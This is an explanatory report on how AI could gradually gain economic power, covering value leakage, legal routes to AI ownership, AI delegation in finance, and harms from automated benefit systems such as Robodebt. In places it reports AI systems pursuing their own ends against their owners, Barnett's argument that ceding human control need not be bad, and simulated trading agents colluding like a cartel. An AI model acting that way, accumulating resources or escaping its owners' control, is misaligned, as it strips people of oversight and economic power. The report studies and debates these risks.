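Trammell and Patel treat AI systems as property, so the income they generate belongs to people. The AI researcher Millidge instead considers a competitive economy with independent AI agents. He argues that people would lose their leading position in it even if they began with all the capital and everything stayed peaceful. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. Millidge gives five reasons for this decline and expects them all to apply again.

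Farmland had been the main source of wealth for centuries, but factories and railways offered higher returns and could grow much faster. A family with a large estate had no particular talent for running a cotton mill, and selling land to buy one was risky. Today's owners of houses, office buildings and established companies may be just as badly placed if most new wealth comes from computing power, AI systems or something nobody has invented yet.

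An obvious defence is to own a small share of every company, but people who own only the established ones may miss most of the growth. Index funds cover large listed companies cheaply, but Millidge points out that no fund holds every start-up, even within Silicon Valley. New firms in fast-growing industries often need little outside money, so their founders can keep most of the shares.

The third reason is value leakage, in which part of the newly created wealth goes to AI systems instead of the people who own the original capital. Suppose software could legally own property, and people own all the computing power and rent it to AI agents that trade on their own account. The market price is $10 an hour. An agent that makes $10.40 from an hour of computing keeps 40 cents, and one with a better idea that makes $14 keeps $4. To leave the agents with nothing, the owners would have to act as a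 monopoly and charge each agent exactly what the computing was worth to it. Feudal landlords came close to this because everybody knew roughly what a field would yield, but nobody knows how much a new kind of business will make.

Critics doubt that the agents would keep much of what they earn. If anyone can copy a good AI agent, the copies will bid against one another for computing until each earns barely more than its running costs. The objection is serious for routine work, where agents are much alike. It is weaker when an agent has information its rivals lack, which is common in new industries.

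The fourth reason is that rapid growth dilutes old fortunes. If new entrants capture even a small part of each round of new wealth, they own part of the capital that produces the next round. Faster growth shortens the time between rounds.

Finally, owners often have little control over what they own. A company's managers know its business in detail, while an investor with shares in 500 companies can't follow any of them closely. Millidge expects AI managers to widen this gap, since they would work faster than their shareholders and coordinate better with one another. People could then lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

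The answer depends heavily on whether AI systems reliably do what their owners want, which researchers call alignment. With well-aligned AI, a shareholder could have an adviser as capable as the company's managers, and would know as much as they did. The Industrial Revolution would have gone very differently if most industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching the aristocrats. Millidge's argument therefore holds only if a fair number of capable AI systems pursue their own ends. Millidge accepts that companies have little direct reason to build such systems, and expects them to arise through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy. Others think companies will want agents that can pursue long-term goals without supervision, for the same reasons they value employees who can.

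### How fast a share can shrink

If 1% of value leaks in each round, the original owners keep 99% of their share, then 99% of that, and so on. After n rounds they have 0.99^n of the total, which falls to half after about 69 rounds. With a 5% leak, it falls to half after about 14 rounds.

This calculation assumes that each round replaces all existing wealth, that the leak never changes and that nothing flows back to people. But in an ordinary year, an economy adds only a few percent to its capital, and people keep what they already had. If only new wealth leaks, a 1% leak means that each time the economy doubles, people's capital grows by a factor of 2^0.99 instead of 2. Their share then halves only after 100 doublings, when the economy is about 10^30 times its original size.

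| Leak | Rounds until people's share halves, if each round replaces all wealth | Doublings of the economy until it halves, if only new wealth leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 100 |
| 5% | 14 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

A small leak is therefore much less alarming than the first calculation suggests, but a large one would matter within a few doublings. Millidge thinks that established owners have usually captured less than half of new value, but the new owners who captured the rest were also people. The leak to self-owning AI systems has so far been close to zero, so we can't estimate from history how large it might become.

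People's share could also shrink without further leakage if AI systems that already owned some capital reinvested more of their income than people did. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all capital, and their capital grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year while people's grows at 10%. The ratio of AI-owned to human-owned capital starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of e^0.1 each year, so the two are equal after ln(99)/0.1 years, or about 46, and people own 1% after about 92.

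The crucial assumption is that AI systems' capital grows ten percentage points a year faster than people's for decades. With a two-point gap, AI systems would take 230 years to own half. Better investing would probably not sustain a ten-point gap, because Trammell and Patel expect people and institutions with the same budget to be able to buy equally good AI advice. Saving more could sustain it. If both sides earned 20% and people spent half of their returns on living, people's capital would grow at 10%. AI systems might spend less, although some would presumably have expensive goals.

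During the first 46 years of this example, people's capital also grows 99-fold. They lose half of the economy while becoming much richer, so their disempowerment is almost purely relative.

### What happened to the landowners

Aristocrats in many countries lost their estates to revolutions and land reform, so their losses are weak evidence about a peaceful transition. Britain is a better test. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found in "Men of Property" (1981) that landowners still made up more than half of the country's richest people until about 1880, roughly a century after the first water-powered cotton mills. Cheap imported grain then cut farm rents. The landowners' dominance lasted through several generations of industrial growth, although Millidge is right that owning the old capital did not preserve it indefinitely.

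Some of their descendants are still rich. Critics of Millidge take this as evidence that property lasts, but families that kept their money are easier to notice than families that lost it. Even a complete count would mostly show how individual families fared, whereas Millidge's claim is about the power of the class.

The comparison is weak for a more basic reason, because the people who overtook the aristocracy could keep what they earned. A mechanic could save his wages, open a workshop and put the profit into a factory. But when a company owns an AI system, the company keeps everything the system earns. The precedent applies only if AI systems can keep money for themselves and earn more than they cost to run. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who thinks such systems should have legal freedoms, expects that they could earn that much at first, while they were still scarce.

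### Two economies side by side

Growiec and colleagues describe where this could lead in a scenario they call a dual economy. Leaving out taxes and benefits, people's total income in their model is:

Income = (1 − ζ_K) × rK + wH + (1 − ζ_AI) × p × AI

The first term is the return on physical capital, the second is pay for human work, and the third is income from AI services. The two ζ (zeta) terms are the fractions of capital and AI services whose proceeds go outside the population. Growiec and colleagues introduced them to represent foreign ownership, but point out that inequality within a country is the same whether the money goes to foreigners or to independent AI systems.

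In the dual economy, AI systems come to control the income from their own services, so ζ_AI approaches 1 and the third term disappears. They respect human property but buy or build capital of their own. Their part of the economy grows much faster than the human part, so ζ_K also approaches 1 and the human share of the whole economy gradually vanishes.

As in the 46-year example, people could own more while their share of the total shrank toward zero. Growiec and colleagues are more pessimistic, and write that humans would no longer enjoy the benefits of faster growth.

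Inequality among people would probably rise at first, because a few of them own most of the capital and AI companies. It might then fall, because the biggest new fortunes would belong to AI systems, while people would be left with a slow-growing economy that ran on their own capital and work, perhaps with simple AI tools. Everyone has some work to sell, and people could still earn a living from it in that economy. Growiec and colleagues sketch this outcome but don't derive it in detail. It seems to require the human and AI economies to stay fairly separate. If rich people held shares in the AI economy, or if its cheap goods undercut human workers, the gap between people could stay wide. The two economies might also come into conflict over energy, land and minerals.

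### Is a smaller share a loss?

Barnett thinks much of the worry about human disempowerment confuses a violent outcome with a peaceful one. In the violent outcome, AI systems kill people, rob them or make the planet uninhabitable. In the peaceful one, people's share of wealth, status and decisions becomes very small, but they keep their rights and may live better than ever. Many aristocrats benefited from industrialisation, some by investing in it, and their descendants have medicine and comforts that eighteenth-century dukes could not buy. Millidge largely agrees about living standards, and expects most people to be better off for a long time.

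Barnett also argues that the loss of control need not be bad in itself. Parents do not usually feel defeated when their children take over the world, even if the children want different things. Barnett thinks an AI system with a rich mind and its own preferences might deserve the same freedom, and he sees no good reason to deny it that freedom just because it runs on silicon. He adds that AI systems with legal ways to pursue their goals would have less reason to use force.

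Some critics reject the moral argument, replying that anyone can make a takeover look acceptable by deciding to value whoever takes over, so such a decision is no evidence that the result is good. AI systems also might not value people in return. People's concern for minds unlike their own comes from human values, which an AI system need not share, and people themselves treat less powerful animals badly. It is also unsettled whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally, although Barnett thinks a being's preferences could count morally without them.

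Other objections are about who gets richer. The aristocrats who adapted to industry had estates to sell or borrow against, whereas a typical household in the poorer half of the United States has a few thousand dollars in shares, if any. In Trammell and Patel's scenario, average wealth could rise a thousandfold while many people, having spent their last savings, got nothing.

A small share could also put people's absolute wealth at risk. However cheap manufactured goods become, people who receive a thousandth of all income can buy at most about a thousandth of anything in fixed supply that others want just as much. They would also have little influence over the laws protecting their property. Barnett's definition of peaceful disempowerment rules out theft and lethal environmental damage, so it describes a future in which a small share does people no harm. But it doesn't provide a way for them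 to keep their rights once others hold most wealth and power.

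## How could AI systems come to hold money and decide who gets it?

Value leakage can only happen if AI systems have somewhere to keep the money they earn. Banks don't open accounts for software, and courts don't treat it as an owner. But AI systems could also gain economic power by making decisions about money that people still own, much as a pension fund manager decides which companies get billions that belong to other people. At the end of 2026, AI ownership is mostly legal theory, while automated decisions are routine in parts of finance.

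### Can software own anything?

Software can't own property in its own name. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that it has no birth certificate, passport or tax number, so it can't pass a bank's identity checks or sign an enforceable contract. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

Companies offer a possible way round this, because the law already treats them as persons that can own property, sign contracts and sue. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how a person could give software control of money by setting up a limited liability company (LLC). The founder writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, transfers money to it and then resigns as its only member. American LLC law leaves most internal rules to the operating agreement, so Bayern argued that the company could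 carry on with no human members. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that governments would struggle to prevent this, since states and countries compete for company registrations and often don't ask who controls the companies. Critics such as Matthew Scherer reply that legislators wrote these laws for companies with human members, and that judges would refuse to read them so literally. No leading court case has settled the question.

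The rules also vary by state. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, while Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations whose members govern them through software. Many states don't require an LLC to disclose its owners, and the US Treasury has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting theirs. A company that ran itself might therefore go unnoticed for some time.

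A simpler way is to use a human nominee, who opens an account in their own name and spends the money as an AI system directs. Something like this happened with Truth Terminal, a chatbot that its creator, Andy Ayrey, allowed to post on social media. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, and its cryptocurrency was later worth millions of dollars on paper. Legally, those coins could belong only to a person or to an organisation that a person had set up. Because an AI system can't sue, it has little recourse against a nominee who keeps the money.

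An AI system could hold cryptocurrency without a bank. Anyone who has a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend its contents, and the network doesn't check whether they are human. Xu proposes giving AI agents their own wallets so they could earn money, pay one another and buy the computing power and electricity they run on. They would trade through smart contracts, programs that hold a payment and release it on proof that a job is finished. Card processors often charge a minimum of about $0.30 per payment, far too much for an agent buying a single answer from another AI system for $0.001, while some blockchain networks charge only a fraction of a cent.

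However, a wallet gives an agent control of money without a legal claim to it. If a thief copies the key, the agent can't go to court, and whoever runs its hardware can switch it off. The companies that issue the main dollar-backed coins can freeze them. Smart contracts work well when software can check that a job was done, but software can't check whether an electrician rewired a house. An agent with a wallet could buy digital services fairly freely, but it would still need a person or a company to rent a warehouse or buy land for it.

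### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, and the AI manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. One agent could be allowed to read emails but not send money, while another could spend up to $100. A public registry would list these permissions and the human owners. A transaction that exceeded an agent's authority would fail, as a card payment does when it goes over the limit.

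The proposal is mainly a way to hold AI agents accountable. An AI agent can copy itself, split a job among dozens of copies and delete them afterwards, so it may be impossible to tell which one to punish. A fine on an A-corp would take away resources that its AI managers need for their goals, whichever copies did the damage. Arbel and colleagues expect this to give the managers a reason to obey the law and to keep untrustworthy agents away from the company's money. They think the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to work through A-corps, because people harmed by an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, may have had no chance to check its credentials beforehand.

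People would own every A-corp, so they could take all its profits as dividends or close it down. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let successful AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Suppose an A-corp makes $100,000 and the owner lets its managers spend $5,000 as they like. That would be a 5% leak. If the same leak applied to all new wealth and the managers saved the money, people's share of the economy would halve after the economy had doubled about 20 times.

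One objection to A-corps is that they would speed up gradual disempowerment by helping AI systems accumulate resources. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the returns from automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money to people, perhaps as a universal basic income. This might do less economic harm than taxing people, since AI systems may not work less when taxed. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries, or let them grow only after they had proved trustworthy.

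This is a good answer to anyone who compares A-corps with a world in which AI earns nothing. A register of human owners would also make taxation and shutdown much easier than anonymous wallets would. But the answer depends on governments continuing to respond to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt governments would do so once most of their revenue came from AI. Goldstein and Salib have separately defended AI property rights as a way to reduce conflict between people and AI.

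### What AI decides in finance

AI can make decisions about money without any of these legal devices. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms behave. Of the firms surveyed, 86% have adopted AI, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). 80% have deployed AI agents, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and they described their own practices. The Bank's 2024 survey also reported 2%, but that was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decisions, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy has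 stayed the same.

Payments are already heavily automated. Software decides within a fraction of a second whether a card payment looks fraudulent. People could not review each payment, but they do control the rules. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. An AI agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to stop them, but the bank's fraud team has to approve each rule. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and it contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses over a year.

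Banks are more cautious about letting AI send money. In "AI agents for cash management in payment systems" (2025), written for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai tested a general-purpose OpenAI model on simulated situations in which a bank had to choose which payments to send immediately and how much cash to hold back for urgent ones. With no special training, the model made choices much like those of a prudent human cash manager. But it only made recommendations, and the situations were far simpler than those a real bank faces.

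Whether AI already trades shares by itself depends on what counts as AI. For decades, algorithms have bought and sold shares without a person approving each order, following strategies that people designed and tested. By common estimates, high-frequency firms, which trade within fractions of a second, account for roughly half of American share trading. Firms are much more reluctant to let an AI agent choose what to trade. Fewer than a tenth of those in the British survey expect agents to execute trades within the next year, and the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence of fully autonomous trading by generative AI. But firms are exploring agents that scan the news, look for opportunities and prepare orders, which could leave a person with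 little to do except approve them.

Asset managers mostly use AI for suggestions. Private equity firms use it to find companies worth considering, and human investment teams decide whether to buy them. Robo-advisers, which are automated investment services, build and rebalance customers' portfolios themselves, usually from a list of funds that people have chosen. The International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. AI-driven funds were a tiny part of the market, but money would move much faster if they became a large part.

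AI most often makes the final decision in consumer lending. The Financial Stability Board reports that several banks use AI models to approve or decline applications for credit cards, car loans and higher credit limits. Upstart, an American company that assesses borrowers for banks, reported in 2025 that about 90% of its loans involved no human work on its side from the first enquiry to the payout. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses may struggle to find a person who can overrule it.

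People still approve most business loans. At one medium-sized bank, AI drafts the credit proposal in 15 minutes instead of more than a day, and a human approver makes the decision. Another bank's models flagged over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. The bank contacted flagged businesses, and more than 80% of them avoided default. Some of those businesses would probably have recovered anyway, and the 95% figure doesn't include false alarms.

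Insurers use AI to set prices, spot fraud and handle claims. One large international insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a potential customer. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, down from one to three days, and an underwriter reviews it. The Financial Stability Board says a person might always need to make some decisions, such as approving health insurance claims, because accuracy matters more than speed.

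Much of the control that financial firms are giving up goes to other companies. Outside suppliers provide the AI in 53% of British financial firms' most important systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships the firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances. A supplier could change a model without telling the bank, which might change thousands of loan decisions. For now, this gives more power to a few technology companies than to AI systems themselves.

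### Agents that can spend money

Consumers have also begun to delegate spending to AI agents. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can buy things through accounts that the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Some of them may not let Muse spend money.

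Payment companies have designed standards to establish what the customer authorised. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, a customer can sign a digital mandate for a particular basket of goods. They can also set conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200, and let the agent buy when it finds a match. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, can give the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a fixed amount and for a limited time, so the agent never needs the card number. Visa and Mastercard have systems that help shops distinguish authorised agents from other bots. Coinbase's x402 is closer to Xu's proposal. When a website requests payment, the agent's software sends cryptocurrency, and the website provides the data or service without requiring an account.

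Requiring human approval only for large payments doesn't limit how much an AI agent can spend in total. Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 payments a day. If checking a payment takes a minute, checking them all takes 167 hours, which is full-time work for about 21 people. One person can check the largest 1% in under two hours. But if only payments above $100 need approval, the agent can spend $99,000 without approval by making 1,000 payments of $99. The company also needs limits on the total, on who can receive money and on how quickly the agent can spend it.

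Regulators are still working out the rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering an agent's identity, the authority its user has given it, how it carries out transactions and who is accountable for them, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested requiring two people to authorise large transactions and denying agents direct access to payment systems. Its final, non-binding guidance, published in October, adds that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports. The Board also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals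 in unexpected ways.

### Why firms hand over more authority

Competition pushes firms to give AI more authority, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. For example, a global bank found that AI roughly halved the time its corporate relationship managers spent preparing for meetings and let them have around three times as many conversations with clients. Competitors who prepared without AI would struggle to keep up.

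AI is also easy to scale. A company can run as many copies of a working AI system as its computing budget allows, at any hour, whereas a loan officer takes years to train. Speed matters most against automated opponents. Criminals can use AI to find and exploit software flaws quickly, so a bank that waits for a committee to approve its response may already have lost the money. As firms come to expect automation, they may stop training people for the work, which makes it harder to return to human staff.

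Kulveit and colleagues add that employers face more rules when they hire people than when they use AI. An American employer who pays a clerk $50,000 owes another $3,825 in payroll tax and has to follow laws on minimum pay and workplace safety. Employers have no equivalent obligations when they use software. This argument is stronger for labour costs than for financial decisions, because regulators supervise financial decisions closely whether a person or a machine makes them. Under the Financial Stability Board's draft, firms and individuals are ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

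That accountability slows delegation. Suppose letting AI make a decision alone saves $2 of staff time, while a serious mistake costs $5,000. Delegation then pays only if the AI makes fewer than one extra serious mistake in every 2,500 decisions. This would explain why many firms use agents but few trust them with much autonomy. It also suggests that the reluctance may not last, because more kinds of decisions become worth delegating as AI becomes more reliable.

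### When markets move faster than people

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. American regulators reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Markets were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm, a large investment firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The firm had set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly tried to sell them again, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. A rise in volume from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts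 a minute, for example, would have increased its sales from 1,800 to 5,400, even if the same few firms did all the extra trading.

In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many firms had meanwhile switched off their trading systems, which left some shares with almost no buyers, and a few sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level.

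Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the crash. Kirilenko and co-authors later found that high-frequency traders did not start it but made it worse. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing deceptive orders that day. Fairly simple programs caused the crash by reacting to each other before people understood what was happening, and no AI system needed to have a crash as its goal.

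The safeguards that followed mostly act automatically. Exchanges now block trades in a share at prices too far from its recent average, and pause trading if the price stays at the limit. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Brokers must also check orders for obvious errors before sending them to an exchange. These measures help, but they can fail or cause problems of their own. In 2012, when brokers already had to check orders, a faulty software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. On one day in August 2015, nearly 1,300 automatic pauses made some funds harder to price.

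More capable AI could create problems that price limits don't catch, because a market can be rigged while its prices stay stable. Wharton's Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, with Yan Ji, simulated markets in which AI programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs came to restrain their trading in ways that raised their joint profits, as a cartel would, although they never communicated and nobody had told them to cooperate.

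Exchange safeguards don't cover bank deposits either. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, mostly with ordinary phones and computers. If millions of personal agents watched for bad news about banks and moved their owners' savings, a run could start within minutes and continue overnight. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that autonomous AI could increase volatility and pressure on cash when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

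### How far AI is from controlling finance

AI systems are a long way from controlling the financial system. They would need standing permission to move large sums, which very few firms give them. Courts, regulators and central banks can still freeze accounts, close markets and take over failing banks, and an agent's owner can usually revoke its access. Agents also work for rival firms, so they would have to coordinate far more broadly than the trading programs in the Wharton simulation. And to keep the proceeds for themselves, they would need a reliable way to own property.

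People could lose practical control with fewer steps than that. A bank's managers could keep the legal right to overrule its AI but no longer have enough trained staff to judge when they should. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board accepts that people cannot monitor AI agents' decisions in real time as use of the agents grows. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes how this leads to AI systems supervising one another.

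It would be hard to tell from outside when AI systems had started deciding who gets money. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that there are not yet comparable worldwide data on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms check for reviewers who always approve what an agent recommends. A long run of approvals could mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading its recommendations.

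## What happens to people when an automated system cuts off their money?

The best evidence comes from government benefit systems, because courts and public inquiries have made officials explain how their software worked, which banks rarely have to do. Most of these systems were much simpler than the AI agents that financial firms are now testing, and one relied on little more than division. But each could stop a payment or create a debt before anyone had properly checked the person's circumstances.

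### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to find and recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

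Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops working and claims benefits. The system assumes she earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had no job. It flags an overpayment, although she reported her income correctly. She has to prove what she earned, perhaps with payslips from several years ago. If she can't, the government records a debt and can take the money from later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

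In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the government's unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. An error rate is hard to give because no debt based only on income averaging was lawful, yet some people had been overpaid, and some owed at least as much as the government took.

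Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. A tribunal later rejected the method repeatedly, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. Many people never appealed, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not answer the letters because of disability or distress.

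In 2020, the government agreed to cancel the debts and return the money. A class action brought another A$112 million in 2021. The court approved A$475 million more in June 2026, after a public inquiry uncovered new documents. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Shares would average A$3,800 before deductions. Those who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 or try to prove a larger loss. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. Beach expects the last payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

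### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide fraud cases without human involvement from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records, which covered whole quarters, so it could make the same kind of mistake as Robodebt. When a claim didn't match the records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, that the system automatically found fraud if they didn't answer within ten days.

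Under Michigan law at the time, a fraud finding carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Suppose the couple who lost their jobs to software had collected $1,500 a month for three months when the agency accused them of fraud. The agency could demand the $4,500 back plus an $18,000 penalty, or $22,500 in total, when they had only about $15,900 left in savings.

Grant Bauserman, the lead claimant in a later class action, received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible for the benefits, and it later returned the money.

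The state's own review, the Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 cases that people had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had handled after MiDAS flagged them. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the two groups may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a very high error rate.

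Journalists often quote an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). Both figures need careful reading, because in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS had thus often detected a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud. For the couple, that mistake would account for $18,000 of the $22,500.

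The agency refunded about $20.8 million. Compensation for the harm itself took longer because the state argued until 2022 that people could not sue for damages. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. That would have been about $500 for each of the 40,000 people whom MiDAS wrongly accused, by Michigan Public's (2022) count. But many of them got nothing, because an earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first took money before 9 March 2015.

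### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped choose which families to investigate over childcare benefit, and officials made the decisions. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in "Xenophobic Machines" (2021) that not having Dutch nationality raised the score and that officials didn't learn why the model had picked a family. The Dutch data protection authority judged the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

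Much of the harm came from the rules that officials applied next. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not document their full contribution could lose the whole year's benefit. For example, a family that had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it because it could not document €200 of its own payments. The tax authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency, and it refused payment plans to parents it considered seriously at fault.

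Nobody knows how often the model was wrong. The best available count comes from the compensation programme, which had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as victims by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch finance ministry's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These parents came forward themselves, and the model had not selected all of them, so the count doesn't give the model's error rate. The programme's initial check was also unreliable. About 14,740 of the recognised victims, roughly a third, had failed it before a fuller assessment found in their favour.

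Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is €40,418. The recovery operation has a budget of €11.3 billion, according to government answers published on berthub.eu in March 2026. That is about €258,000 per recognised parent, though the budget also covers debt relief, support for children and former partners, and a large administration.

The government hoped to finish the financial part of the redress by the end of 2027 but now expects to miss that target, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one of the two routes for claiming further damages handles about 300 cases a month but needs to handle at least 675. New claims are still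 possible. In November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the state had also acted unlawfully towards one victim's children, because it could have foreseen that years of debt collection would harm them, according to van Arendonk's *Rechter oordeelt* (2026).

### Fingerprints for food

None of these cases had a comparison group, so they can't show exactly how much harm the software added. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Jharkhand comes closer. The state sells heavily subsidised grain through licensed shops, and some dealers steal part of it. To prevent this, officials began requiring a member of each household to scan a fingerprint, which a machine checked against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system.

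The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar randomly selected which of 132 sub-districts, where about 15 million people were entitled to rations, would introduce the identity checks first. "Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs" (2020) reports that the checks alone did not reduce theft and that the average household received about as much as before. But the value of rations fell by about 10% for the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began.

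In 2017, the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. If the records implied that a dealer still had stock, the state sent less. Some dealers no longer had that grain, so their customers went short. Theft fell substantially, but the economists estimate that between a fifth and a third of the reduction in supply came out of households' rations. The state suspended the policy within months.

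Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand also cancelled about 6% of ration cards in the ten districts studied, officially to remove fakes. In related work, the same economists found that nearly nine in ten of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. This is about the closest case in the evidence to an administrative system cutting off food itself for families that depend on rations.

### Loans and bank accounts

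Private lenders also turn away people who would have repaid, but researchers seldom see enough lending records to count these people. Using unusually good American data, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in "How Costly Is Noise?" (2021) that credit scores were about 5% to 10% less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers than for others. The main cause was thin credit histories, so a better algorithm using the same records would not help much.

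"Invisible Primes" (2022), a study of Upstart's lending by Marco Di Maggio and co-authors, found that information about education and employment identified reliable borrowers whom conventional scores would have rejected. But "Predictably Unequal?" (2022), by Andreas Fuster and co-authors, applied machine learning to American mortgage records and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to gain from its use.

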